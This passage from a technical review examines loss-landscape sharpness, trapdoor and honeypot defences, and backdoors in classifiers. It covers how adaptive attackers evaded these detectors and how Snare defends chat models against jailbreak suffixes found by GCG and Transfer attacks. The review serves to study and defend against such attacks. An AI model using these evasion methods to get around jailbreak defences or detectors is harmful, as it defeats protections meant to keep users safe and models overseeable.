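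Adversarial training affects whether the attack ends in a flat region. In the 2024 paper, versions of WideResNet-28-4 were trained against PGD with limits from 1/255 to 8/255, then all attacked with 20 steps and a limit of 12/255. For networks trained at up to 3/255, sharpness rose and fell much as before, but later in the attack. At 4/255 and 5/255 it peaked later still, and for networks trained above 5/255 the images stayed in sharp regions to the end. Reaching flat regions on these networks required a much stronger attack, with 50 steps and a limit of 24/255.

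A detector that looks for images where the loss is unusually flat could therefore miss ordinary attacks on an adversarially trained network, because the attacked images may still be near the peak in sharpness. It could also miss fast gradient sign method attacks on undefended networks, since the method's single step often ends in a sharp region.

If the peak occurs when the label flips, its position on the path should reflect how robust the network is. Durgule recorded when the label flipped for 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images per model. The number of steps before the first misclassification separated the models more clearly than the loss curve or the stability of the gradient's direction did.

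The 2024 paper also followed jailbreak attacks, which alter a prompt until a language model gives an answer that it was trained to refuse. It used 100 harmful requests and three models of about seven billion parameters, and ran each attack for 100 iterations. For Vicuna, the average sharpness rose and then slowly fell. The pattern was weaker for Guanaco, and the prompts for Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions. Walter and colleagues suspect that stronger attacks would reach flat regions here as well, but for now these prompts look more like attacks on adversarially trained image models. (A detector for altered text, described in a later section, accordingly looks for high sharpness.)

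### Scaling the weights

To study sharpness without retraining, Walter and colleagues multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor $s$. Ignoring any bias term, this multiplies every logit by $s$, which changes the model's confidence but not its predicted classes. If a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.99, doubling the logits raises it to about 0.9999, and the confidence sum falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. The squared weight norm grows fourfold, so relative sharpness falls to about a twenty-fourth of what it was.

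On the boundary, the probabilities stay at one half and relative sharpness quadruples. A larger $s$ flattens the confident regions and sharpens the ridge between them, so Walter and colleagues' description of it as flattening the network is accurate only away from the boundary.

Their measurements fit this picture. They first ran a weak attack on the original network, with 25 steps of length 0.001, which left its accuracy at 90.33%. Then they computed the loss of each scaled network along the same paths, for seven values of $s$ from 0.25 to 50. In their example, the loss at $s = 0.5$ rose from the first step. At $s = 50$ it stayed almost constant up to a certain point and then rose sharply. The distance to that point is the width of the "basin" around the image.

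Basin width varied a lot between images. Images with lower sharpness had wider basins, though this correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Some correlation is expected, because when the model classifies an image confidently, a larger gap between logits has to close before the prediction changes.

The basins are small compared with the changes ordinary attacks make. The whole path in this experiment was 0.025 long, while changing every pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image about 1.7, roughly 70 times as far.

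Low sharpness also doesn't show which network is more robust. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had basins about 20 times wider than those of the ordinary one, but a similar Hessian trace (1.0 against 0.6). Walter and colleagues attribute this to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

They also prove that low sharpness at a clean image limits how fast the loss can rise nearby. Because the last layer is linear, any change in the features has the same effect on the logits as some change in the weights, so curvature in the weights also limits the effect of changing the image. Suppose that the features change at most $\Lambda$ times as fast as the image, that they have length at least $r$, and that there are $k$ classes. For images of length at most 1 and changes of length at most $\delta$, the rise in loss is at most

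$$\frac{\delta^2 \Lambda^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa + \frac{\delta^3 \Lambda^6}{24\,r^3}\,k m$$

The second term doesn't contain $\kappa$, so even a perfectly flat point has only a limited guarantee. With 10 classes, 512 features, $r = 1$ and $\Lambda = 10$, which is probably generous for a real network, setting $\kappa = 0$ rules out a loss increase of 0.69 only for changes smaller than about 0.0015. On the same scale, changing every pixel by 8/255 is a change of about 0.03. The proof also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss. Walter and colleagues don't present the bound as a practical guarantee, and it doesn't restrict the shape of the surface beyond the boundary.

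### From the weights to the pixels

Relative sharpness describes what happens when the weights change, but an attacker changes the pixels. In a ReLU network, the most common kind of image classifier, the two are closely related. Such a network is made of linear pieces, and within one piece the logits are a linear function of the pixels. For two classes, the Hessian of the loss with respect to the input is then

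$$H_x = p(1-p)\,g g^T, \qquad g = \nabla_x Z_1 - \nabla_x Z_2$$

and its largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\,\|g\|^2$. The confidence factor is the same as before, so the input loss surface also stops bending where the model is confident. The other factor is the steepness of the logits at that particular image, which the last layer's weights and features don't determine.

Walter and colleagues derive the layer-by-layer version of this argument. They note that it fails for transformers, because attention layers add their own curvature. The argument also leaves out the creases where two linear pieces meet. In tests on 500 images, they found the same rise and fall of sharpness in each of four earlier layers of WideResNet-28-4.

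To test whether the input surface was flat, they attacked networks with $s$ between 1 and 100, reasoning that gradient attacks must fail on a flat surface. They thought computing the input Hessian would take too much compute. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0% at $s = 1$ to 93% at $s = 100$, the same as on clean images. But the scaled networks still misclassified every adversarial image made at $s = 1$.

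This is gradient masking, as acknowledged in the paper. At $s = 100$, a lead of 5 logits becomes a lead of 500, well past the point where the whole gradient rounds to zero. The failed attacks are therefore weak evidence about curvature, since they probably reflect rounding more than the shape of the surface.

*Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) gives some independent evidence that the loss landscape is flat away from the decision boundary. It uses attacks to estimate how far points lie from the boundary, reports vanishingly small gradients far from the boundary, and recommends a different attack there.

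### Attacks that stay near the boundary

A minimum-distance attack stops soon after the label flips, so by the formula above its images should stay in the curved region. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements for one such attack. A hard-label attacker sees only the predicted class, not probabilities or gradients. The attack picks a direction, searches along it for the boundary, then flips the direction's sign on groups of pixels, keeping each flip that brings the boundary closer. The intermediate images therefore stay close to the boundary.

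Liu and colleagues estimated curvature as the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. They compared eight ways of choosing the first direction on ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. Six had an average curvature between about 57,900 and 60,900 at the starting point. Liu and colleagues' own preferred method averaged 68,502, and an earlier attack, ADBA, averaged 39,408.

A starting point's distance from the original image had little effect on its curvature. One method's starting points were 147.8 away on average and another's 35.1, but their curvatures were 58,167 and 58,308. One would expect this if curvature depends mainly on whether a point is at the boundary.

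Liu and colleagues then followed the attack on 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack's intermediate images had higher average curvature than ADBA's throughout the search. But the paper doesn't report curvature for clean images or PGD end points, so it doesn't show that these values are unusually high. The measurements are consistent with the rise and fall that Walter and colleagues found, but they don't test it.

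This eigenvalue and the curvature of the decision boundary are different quantities, although the paper uses the first to approximate the second. A linear two-class model has a straight boundary, but the eigenvalue at the boundary is $\tfrac{1}{4}\|g\|^2$, which can be arbitrarily large. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures the boundary's curvature directly. It finds higher mean curvature where the boundary separates clean images from adversarial ones than where it separates test images from each other. It also finds that adversarial training straightens both parts.

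The curvature is high only very near the boundary. If the two-class formula roughly holds, an eigenvalue of 58,000 at the boundary implies that the lead changes by about 480 logits per unit of distance. Moving the image 0.01 straight past the boundary would then raise the wrong class's probability from 0.5 to 0.99 and reduce the curvature about thirtyfold.

The same holds for Carlini and Wagner's attack, where the attacker chooses the lead. The two-class confidence sum falls from 0.5 at a lead of zero to 0.013 at a lead of 5 logits.

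### A threshold on sharpness

Walter and colleagues leave a full study of detection to future work but report one preliminary test. They trained a decision stump, a classifier with a single threshold, to separate clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images by their relative sharpness for WideResNet-28-4. Its accuracy was 92% or 93% in each of five cross-validation rounds.

They give no detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If the errors were evenly split between clean and adversarial images, the detector would flag about 8% of clean images, which is far too many where attacks are rare. The test was also static, meaning the attacks were not adapted to evade the detector.

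The 2024 paper suggests that stronger attacks are easier to detect because they end in flatter regions. That is plausible if the attacker always runs PGD to the end, but an attacker who knows about the detector can stop earlier. Relative sharpness starts at the clean image's value, rises above it, and then falls below it, so somewhere past the boundary it must equal the clean value again. The attacker can look for that point, interpolating between two PGD steps if necessary. The image there is misclassified but has exactly the same relative sharpness as the original photograph, so adding an upper threshold to catch images near the peak wouldn't help.

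Walter and colleagues didn't try this attack, but attackers already control the shape of the loss around their final images for other reasons. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) steers adversarial images towards flat peaks of the loss because such images fool other models more often.

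## Trapdoors: minima planted by the defender

Gradient attacks on an ordinary model end at many distant points, and the shape of the loss at those points depends on when the attacker stops. A defender who controls the training can try to decide where attacks end by training in a weakness that an attack should find more easily than the model's natural weaknesses. The defender then flags any input that exploits it. An older version of this idea in computer security is the honeypot, a decoy machine that looks vulnerable and that only an intruder has reason to visit.

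*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to image classifiers and called the planted weakness a trapdoor. The paper reported very high detection rates, but other researchers have since broken the defence twice.

### Pattern, training loss and signature

A trapdoor protects one class $t$, meaning that it should catch attacks whose target is $t$. It consists of a pattern $\delta$, with a brightness value for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern shows. Adding the trapdoor to an image $x$ changes pixel $i$ to

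$$x'_i = (1 - m_i)\,x_i + m_i\,\delta_i$$

In the experiments, the mask is usually 0.1 on a few small squares and 0 everywhere else, so the trapdoor is a faint tint on a small part of the picture. For example, a pixel with brightness 120 becomes 133.5 where the pattern has the value 255. Shan and colleagues used one 6-by-6-pixel square in the bottom right corner to protect a single class. To protect every class, they gave each its own pattern of five smaller squares with random positions and brightness values.

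The defender adds the trapdoor to many randomly chosen training images and relabels them as class $t$. If $x+\Delta$ stands for an image with the trapdoor, the training looks for weights that minimise

$$L(x, y) + \lambda\, L(x+\Delta,\, t)$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean images. The second trains the model to assign any image containing the pattern to class $t$, and $\lambda$ balances the two. With several protected classes, the second term becomes a sum over their trapdoors. An attacker who poisons a model trains it in almost the same way, as the next section describes. The trained models assigned at least 97% of test images with a trapdoor to the intended class, even with 1,283 trapdoors in a face-recognition model.

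The defender then records what a trapdoor looks like inside the network. This signature is the average of the features $\phi$, the activations that feed the last layer, over many images with the trapdoor:

$$S_t = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\phi(x+\Delta)\big]$$

When a new image $x$ arrives and the model assigns it to class $t$, the detector compares its features with the signature for that class:

$$\cos\big(\phi(x), S_t\big) = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot S_t}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|S_t\|}$$

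This cosine similarity is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The detector flags the image if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images. For a 5% false-positive rate, the threshold is the value that 95% of clean images score below.

The geometry of the loss surface only explains why an attack's images should resemble the trapdoor. The detector itself does not compute a loss, gradient or curvature.

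### A sketched minimum and two theorems

Shan and colleagues explain that reason with a drawing of the target-label loss along a line through input space. In the trapdoored model, the curve has a large dip that the ordinary model lacks. An attacker who descends the target-label loss would slide into this dip because it is closer and easier to reach than the natural low regions. The drawing illustrates a hypothesis and was not plotted from measured losses.

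The training loss doesn't guarantee such a dip. Its second term lowers the target-label loss at images that contain the trapdoor, but it doesn't constrain the slope at a clean image, where the attack starts. The low point may also lie outside the range of changes the attacker is allowed. A mask of 0.1 can change a pixel by up to 25.5 brightness levels, while PGD in these experiments could change it by at most 8. An attack therefore often can't copy the pattern and has to produce similar features another way, perhaps through small changes to many more pixels. So it makes sense for the detector to compare features rather than pixels.

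The paper also contains two theorems. Suppose the trapdoor sends images to class $t$ with probability at least $1-\mu$. The first theorem states that if the features of an altered image have cosine similarity close to 1 with those of the trapdoored image, then the altered image also fools the model with probability at least $1-\mu$. This is unsurprising, since the last layer computes the logits from the features alone.

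The second theorem covers attackers whose images differ from the defender's. If the probability of every event differs by at most $\rho$ between the two sets of images, the attack succeeds with probability at least $1-(\mu+\rho)$. With $\mu = 0.03$ and $\rho = 0.05$, this lower bound is 92%.

Both theorems show that an input resembling the trapdoor will fool the model. Detection requires the converse, that an input which fools the model will resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues concede that they haven't proved this and rely on experiments instead. Their proof does make one claim about the attacker's path, that an effective trapdoor makes the direction from $x$ towards $x+\Delta$ the main part of the gradient. They assert this without deriving it, and it isn't true in general.

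Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, give a counterexample. They combine an ordinary classifier $C$ with a network $W$ that reads which trapdoor an image contains, and a network $D$ that outputs nearly 1 if there is a trapdoor and nearly 0 if there isn't:

$$M(x) = D(x)\,W(x) + \big(1 - D(x)\big)\,C(x)$$

This model meets both training goals, because it behaves like $C$ on clean images and like $W$ on images with a trapdoor. But $D$ stays close to 0 throughout a small neighbourhood of a clean image, so the gradient there is almost exactly the gradient of $C$. Since no slope leads from the clean image to the planted low region, an attack follows the ordinary surface to an ordinary adversarial input, which the detector does not catch.

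Nobody would build a trapdoored model this way on purpose, but the example shows that the training goals alone don't determine the outcome. It depends on what ordinary training produces.

### Results against static attackers

Shan and colleagues tested trapdoors on MNIST, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces from YouTube videos. They ran six attacks, each with a chosen target class: the fast gradient sign method, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, a variant of it called ElasticNet, and two attacks for models with unusable gradients, BPDA and SPSA. BPDA replaces a non-differentiable layer with a smooth approximation, and SPSA estimates the gradient from small random steps.

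With one protected class, the detector caught at least 93.8% of adversarial images at a 5% false-positive rate, whatever the dataset and attack. The AUC was above 0.98. With every class protected, the results were as follows:

| Dataset | Classes | Lowest detection rate of the six attacks | Detection rate for PGD | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, trapdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
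| MNIST | 10 | 94.1% | 100% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 95.6% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.0% | 100% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 94.8% | 100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.04%. At a 2% false-positive rate, the lowest detection rate was 88.3%.

The most informative experiment is a control in which Shan and colleagues measured how closely clean and adversarial traffic-sign images matched the trapdoor signature, in both a trapdoored model and an ordinary one. In the trapdoored model, images from all six attacks matched the signature clearly better than clean images did, but in the ordinary model there was no clear separation. Detection also failed when the training set contained too few trapdoored images for the model to learn the pattern. The planted pattern therefore changed where these attacks ended. This doesn't establish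 that they ended in a local minimum, because images can have similar features without the loss rising in every direction around them.

Differences in confidence, which cause problems for detectors based on sharpness, had little effect on trapdoor detection. Shan and colleagues varied the confidence setting in Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is the minimum lead required for the target class, from 0 to 100, and the detection rate stayed between 97% and 100%. The detection rate of a method based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which a later section covers, fell below 2% at a setting of 50.

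They also tried several ways around the defence. An attacker who can only query the model might train a copy and attack that, but the copy inherited the trapdoor, and the detector still caught over 95% of the resulting images. An attacker who knows the trapdoor exactly could train it out of a copy. On the traffic signs, the detector then caught only 7.42% of the images made on the cleaned copy. But across the datasets and attacks, at most 6.7% of the images made on the cleaned copies fooled the deployed model. Images made on the model as it was before the defender added the trapdoor fooled the deployed model at most 3% of the time.

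Shan and colleagues conclude that adding a trapdoor changes a model so much that attacks no longer carry over. I.e. removing the trapdoor gains the attacker nothing. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all these attacks had a target class, and targeted attacks often fail to carry over between models anyway. When Zhang and colleagues attacked an undefended CIFAR-10 model through a substitute, targeted attacks succeeded between 2.9% and 14.3% of the time, while PGD without a target succeeded 62.9% of the time. (Their substitute had different training data, so the comparison is rough.)

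### Carlini's retest and the amended defence

After a conference accepted the paper, Nicholas Carlini, co-author of the Carlini and Wagner attack, offered to test the defence. In 2020 he reduced the baseline version's detection rate to 0% and its AUC to 0.02, meaning that the adversarial images almost always resembled the trapdoor less than clean images did. He changed the images no more than the original attacks had.

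The detector flags only inputs whose features resemble the signature, so the attacker looks for a misclassified input whose features don't. An estimate of the signature is enough for this search.

A trapdoor adds a weakness to the model but leaves at least some of the natural ones in place. The standard attacks ended near the trapdoor because nothing in their objective discouraged it. When the objective includes a term that discourages ending there, the search finds other adversarial inputs within the same distance. The high detection rates therefore depended on the attackers' objective as much as on the loss surface.

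Shan and colleagues reported Carlini's attacks in the final paper and tried two amendments. The first compares only a random subset of the neurons with the signature and changes the subset often, so that the attacker doesn't know which neurons are being compared. Earlier tests suggested that this would weaken detection only a little, since comparing about 900 neurons chosen at random from the later layers of the traffic-sign model still detected over 96% of static attacks. The second plants several trapdoors for each class, which covers more of the feature space and, they hypothesise, removes some of the natural adversarial inputs.

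Shan and colleagues tested both amendments on MNIST. Against an attacker who knew the trapdoors exactly, the unamended defence let through nearly 90% of attacks. Using only 5% of the neurons in each comparison reduced that to about 40%, and adding extra trapdoors made little further difference. Against an attacker who had to estimate the signatures, the two amendments together reduced the share of attacks that got through to below 40%. Each figure comes from 50 attacks (ten on each of five models), so the margin of error around 40% is roughly 14 percentage points. Shan and colleagues call the results preliminary and say much more work is needed.

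In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) attacked the improved version, which uses random neuron subsets, on CIFAR-10. They succeeded 100% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate, and the defence's designers confirmed the result. This would make sense if the adversarial features differ from the signature across most of the network, because they would then also differ on almost any random subset of neurons.

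### Attractors: a condition on the gradient

Zhang and colleagues wanted a planted weakness that attacks have to approach, so they defined one by the direction of the gradient. A point $x_0$ is an attractor if, everywhere in some region around it,

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; x_0 - x\big) \geq 1 - \mu$$

where $L$ is the loss that the attack uses and $\mu$ is a small tolerance. An attack that climbs $L$ from anywhere in this region moves towards $x_0$. Targeted attacks descend a loss and untargeted ones climb it, so the defender needs attractors of both kinds, which Zhang and colleagues call potholes and bumps.

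To make them, they use digital watermarking, which hides a message in an image through slight changes to its pixels. A watermark decoder $W$ takes an image and outputs, for each possible message, how strongly the image carries it. Zhang and colleagues pair each class with one message and add the decoder's outputs to the classifier's:

$$M(x) = \frac{C(x) + W(x)}{|C(x) + W(x)|}$$

An attack that raises the score for "dog" now also writes the "dog" message into the image. The detector uses only $W(x)$. It flags an image if one message is unusually strong, which points to a targeted attack, or unusually weak, which suggests that an untargeted attack has lowered the correct class's score. It also flags an unusually large spread across the messages.

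This works only if the decoder's gradients guide attacks while the classifier's outputs determine predictions. On MNIST, the decoder's outputs were much smaller than the classifier's, but its gradients were much larger. A function can have small outputs and large gradients if it oscillates rapidly, as one of the watermarking schemes does. It divides the brightness scale into short steps that alternately represent 0 and 1. With a step of 3, changing almost any pixel by at most 3 levels can make it carry either value, so every photograph has a watermarked image close to it.

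Zhang and colleagues then measured the effect that Shan and colleagues had only sketched. For 10,000 MNIST images, they compared the direction of the attack's gradient with the direction to the nearest attractor. The cosine similarity was above 0.8, but the original classifier's gradients showed no such alignment.

The evaluation covered 18 attacks. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 90.1% to 90.0%. PGD still changed the prediction 94.6% of the time, but the detector caught 99.9% of those images at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. For the two attacks it handled worst, it caught 81.1%. On MNIST, the attractors also stopped many attacks outright, and PGD's success rate fell from 100% to 6.9% before any detection. The ripples therefore seem to trap the search on MNIST and mostly to make successful attacks detectable on CIFAR-10.

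These attacks were static, but an attacker who can see the weights can separate the decoder from the classifier and attack the classifier alone. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues trained a single network to do both jobs, with a simpler watermark. They suspect that someone could still separate the two.

They also tried smoothing the gradient over successive steps and over noisy copies of the image, much as Eustratiadis and colleagues did against randomised defences. At a 0.5% false-positive rate on CIFAR-10, the combined attack succeeded without detection 24.3% of the time against the original design, which has ripples at two scales, and 46.2% of the time against the merged network. Zhang and colleagues distinguish attractors from gradient masking because the gradients exist and the attacker can compute them. But these gradients reveal little about the underlying classifier, and a technique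 that attackers use against masking also works here, at least partly.

Attacks made on a substitute model mostly avoid the attractors. PGD attacks made this way succeeded 59.0% of the time against the merged network before the detector was applied, compared with 62.9% against an undefended model. Zhang and colleagues reduced the merged network's rate to 13.2% by adding an adversarially trained classifier and flagging every image on which the two models disagree. Most of that protection presumably comes from the second classifier.

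### Several minima for text: DARCY

Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, planted trapdoors in text classifiers. Their defence, DARCY, targets universal triggers, which are short phrases that make a classifier choose a class $t$ when the attacker adds them to any text. The attacker searches for the phrase $S$ that minimises the total target-label loss over a collection of texts $x_i$ from other classes:

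$$\min_S \; -\sum_i \ln p_t(S \oplus x_i)$$

where $\oplus$ joins the phrase to the text. Two words were enough to bring one classifier's accuracy on film reviews below 3%. Text has no small changes like those to a pixel's brightness, so the search replaces words instead, and a local minimum is a phrase that no such replacement improves.

A universal trigger is easier to anticipate than an attack on a single image, because the attacker needs one phrase that works on all texts. Le and colleagues found that repeated searches usually ended at the same few phrases, even when they started from random words.

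DARCY picks several trapdoor words for each class, adds them to texts from the other classes, and trains the model to assign those texts to the protected class, using the same two-part loss as for images. In one example, "queen gambit" protects the positive class of a review classifier. DARCY chooses words that move texts far from the other classes in the model's last layer. It also keeps the words for one class close together in meaning and away from the words for other classes. A small second network then uses the last layer's output to detect whether a text contains a trigger. This network is needed because an attack may end at a neighbouring word, which a search for the planted words would miss.

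Against attackers who knew nothing of the defence, the AUC was about 0.99 in most cases, with a false-positive rate below 1% on average. The more interesting tests concern the number of trapdoors. Le and colleagues had an attacker ignore the 20 most promising words at every step, so as to avoid unusually strong minima. The comparison below covers two kinds of classifier, a recurrent network (RNN) and the language model BERT, on two sets of film reviews (MR and SST):

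| Classifier and dataset | Detection rate, one trapdoor per class | Detection rate, five per class | False-positive rate, one and five |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN, MR | 50.4% | 87.6% | 0.8% and 2.9% |
| BERT, MR | 50.7% | 85.3% | 3.9% and 4.0% |
| RNN, SST | 39.6% | 89.4% | 0.2% and 3.2% |
| BERT, SST | 1.6% | 89.4% | 1.6% and 1.6% |

An attacker who avoids the easiest route often escapes a single trapdoor, but when there are five, the next-easiest route tends to lead to another trapdoor. Extra trapdoors helped much less in Shan and colleagues' image tests, perhaps because the attacker there used the signatures themselves, while the attacker here only skips words.

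A better-informed attacker ran the search ten times, treated the resulting phrases as likely trapdoors, and trained an imitation of the detector to use as a target for evasion. This reduced the detection rate to almost zero when each class had one trapdoor. The rate was about 90% in most cases with more than five trapdoors per class, and above 98% with ten or more.

Le and colleagues also gave the attacker the real detector. The detection rate then dropped sharply however many trapdoors they planted, although five helped somewhat for one type of network. They conclude that access to the detector is the most important factor in defeating a honeypot. DARCY's results with many trapdoors therefore depend on keeping its second network secret. Carlini's attack worked on images using only an estimated signature.

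### Honeypots for language models

In several recent defences, "honeypot" means another kind of decoy. *HoneyRoute* (2026) sends requests that look malicious to a decoy model, and *HoneyTrap* (2026) answers them with misleading replies that simulate progress. *HoneypotNet* (2025) defends against model theft by planting a backdoor in any copy that a thief trains on the model's outputs. None is designed to plant a minimum where a search for adversarial inputs will end.

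*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) plants minima in chat models to defend against jailbreak suffixes, which are strings of tokens (words or word fragments) that an attacker adds to a harmful request to make the model comply. The attacker typically looks for a suffix $S$ with a low target-label loss $L(S)$, where the target is a compliant answer.

The defender picks 100 rare trap tokens and fine-tunes the model on pairs of suffixes. One is a random suffix $S$, and the other, $S'$, is the same suffix with one token replaced by a trap token. Two of the penalties in the training together push the loss towards

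$$\eta \;\leq\; L(S') \;\leq\; L(S) - \gamma$$

The right-hand side makes a trap token lower the attacker's loss by a margin $\gamma$, so that it looks like progress. The left-hand side keeps the loss above a level $\eta$, so that the model should still not comply. If training succeeds, the loss surface has a dip whose minimum is too high to be useful to the attacker. Another penalty acts directly on the gradient so that it ranks a trap token as the best replacement. The last penalty makes the model favor a harmless reply that isn't a refusal, because some attacks stop as soon as the model stops refusing.

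Shan and colleagues' trapdoors let the attack succeed and then flag it. Here, the attack should fail in the planted minimum, and if it succeeds anyway, the trap tokens in the suffix should reveal it. The defense flags a prompt if the share of trap tokens in it exceeds a threshold. On ordinary text, it wrongly flagged 0.23% of inputs for two of the models and 4.95% for the third.

Du and colleagues tested three models with five attacks, using 100 harmful requests for each combination. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. With Snare, they produced 124 jailbreaks in 1,500 attempts, or 8.27%. Tracing caught 109 of these, leaving 15, or 1% of attempts. But 91 of the 109 came from one attack, Transfer. For the other four attacks, tracing caught 18 of 33 jailbreaks, or 55%.

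It isn't clear that the planted minima account for most of Snare's protection. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard attack that uses gradients to choose token replacements, succeeded on 28% of requests against the undefended Qwen model and on none with Snare. Yet only 20% of the suffixes it found contained a trap token. When Du and colleagues left out the penalty that creates the minima, that share fell to 6%, but the attack still succeeded on only 1% of requests.

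The fine-tuning evidently makes the model harder to jailbreak more generally. Du and colleagues show that extra refusal training alone doesn't explain this. When they fine-tuned Qwen on refusals to the same requests, another attack still succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 0% for Snare. They also describe the new loss surface as rugged and say that a search on it keeps changing direction. That could indicate gradient masking, although Snare also did well against attacks that don't use gradients.

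The adaptive tests all used GCG on Qwen. When attackers knew every trap token and avoided them, only 1% of their suffixes contained one, so tracing had almost no trap tokens to detect, but the attackers still achieved no jailbreaks. Attackers with the same knowledge and up to 4,000 search steps also achieved none. These results support the claim that Snare resists GCG, but they hardly test the tracing, because no attack succeeded.

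The Transfer attack would have been the harder adaptive test, since it gets through most often. It produced 91 jailbreaks in 300 attempts despite the fine-tuning, and only the trap tokens revealed them. The adaptive tests don't include a version that avoids those tokens, so the evidence for tracing this attack still comes only from static tests.

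## Backdoors: minima planted by an attacker

An attacker who can poison the training data can plant a backdoor much as a defender plants a trapdoor, by adding a trigger pattern to some images and relabelling them as a target class $t$. The trained model still classifies ordinary images correctly, but it assigns nearly any image with the trigger to class $t$, so the attacker has literally created a minimum in the loss landscape.

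An ordinary adversarial attack on such a model might rediscover the trigger, even if the person running it doesn't know about the backdoor, because the trigger is a small change that gives almost any image a low loss on the target label. The reason an attack would move toward the trigger is easy to see in a linear model, where each training step on a triggered image $x+P$ adds a multiple of $x+P$ to the weights for class $t$. The trigger $P$ stays the same while the photographs vary, so those weights build up a component along $P$. A gradient step that raises the score of class $t$ then also adds a little of the trigger to the image.

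There are two reasons to doubt this in a deep network. First, a white square changes a few pixels by up to 255 brightness levels, while PGD is usually limited to changes of 8 levels per pixel. Second, the planted low region is on the target-label loss surface, but an untargeted attack climbs the true-label surface. Each wrong class affects the direction of that climb in proportion to its current probability, by the gradient formula given earlier, and the target class $t$ may have almost no probability at a clean image.

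### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, search for the short route directly. For each class $t$, they look for one mask $m$ and one pattern $\delta$ that send all clean images to that class, blending them into the image by the same formula as a trapdoor:

$$\min_{m,\,\delta}\; \sum_x L\big((1-m)\,x + m\,\delta,\; t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The second term keeps the mask small, and the search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the model classifies over 99% of the images as class $t$. If the model has a backdoor for that class, the mask need not be larger than the attacker's trigger. Clean classes should need much larger masks.

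An outlier rule then compares the mask sizes. Suppose ten classes need masks of size 16, 50, 55, 58, 62, 66, 70, 72, 78 and 85. The median is 64, and the median distance from it is 8.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives 12.6. The first mask is 48 below the median, so its class has an anomaly index of 48/12.6, or 3.8. The rule treats a class as poisoned if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

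The index was above 3 for all six poisoned models in the main test and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The rule also flagged 23 clean classes in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes.

The recovered triggers weren't always the planted ones. In two models that other researchers had poisoned, the original masks had sizes of 3,481 and 3,598, but the search found masks of 311 and 574 in a different part of the image. Poisoning had made the models vulnerable to smaller triggers than the ones the attacker designed. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar result for two poisoned chat models, in which other trigger words, and other positions in the prompt, also activated the backdoors.

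The outlier rule assumes that most classes are clean. If the four smallest masks in the example all had size 16, the median would still be 64, but the median distance from it would rise to 17.5. Each poisoned class would then have an index of only 1.85, and the rule would miss all four. Wang and colleagues could detect up to 3 poisoned classes out of 10 on MNIST and about 8 out of 43 on traffic signs. Beyond that point, the search still recovered the triggers, so someone inspecting the masks could have noticed them. The rule also misses large triggers. On the 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs, the index fell below the threshold once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels.

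Small changes can also push inputs into a clean class. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a recovered "trigger" that works almost perfectly for a class nobody poisoned. On CIFAR-10, one such pattern looks like an airplane. The same paper notes that the search for a trigger can get stuck in local minima and miss a simple patch. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) found small recovered triggers for both clean and poisoned class pairs with WaNet, a backdoor whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. *Universal Soldier* (2023) starts from universal adversarial perturbations, single changes that make the model misclassify most images, and reports 98% accuracy in detecting poisoned CIFAR-10 models, compared with 93% for Neural Cleanse.

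### Adversarial and triggered images compared

Neural Cleanse looks for one change that works on every image, and that change can alter pixels freely. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) tested whether an ordinary attack on a single image also leads toward the backdoor in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They poisoned 10% of the training images and used five kinds of trigger: a patch (BadNets), a blended-in picture (Blend), faint stripes (SIG), a pattern that varies with the image (DynamicAtt), and warping (WaNet). They then ran untargeted attacks on the poisoned models and on clean ones.

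On the clean CIFAR-10 model, the adversarial images were spread evenly over the wrong classes, which would put about 11% in each. On the models poisoned with WaNet, more than 40% landed in the backdoor's target class, whichever of the ten classes that was. The target class also dominated for the other triggers and on traffic signs.

To compare the images inside the network, Mu and colleagues took the output of the last convolutional layer, just before the final classification layer. They measured the straight-line distance from the triggered image's features to those of two adversarial images, one made on a clean model and one made on the poisoned model. These are the results for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

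| Trigger | Distance, adversarial image from clean model | Distance, adversarial image from poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| SIG | 135.91 | 78.18 |
| Blend | 124.22 | 75.09 |
| DynamicAtt | 40.42 | 28.66 |
| WaNet | 48.13 | 15.85 |

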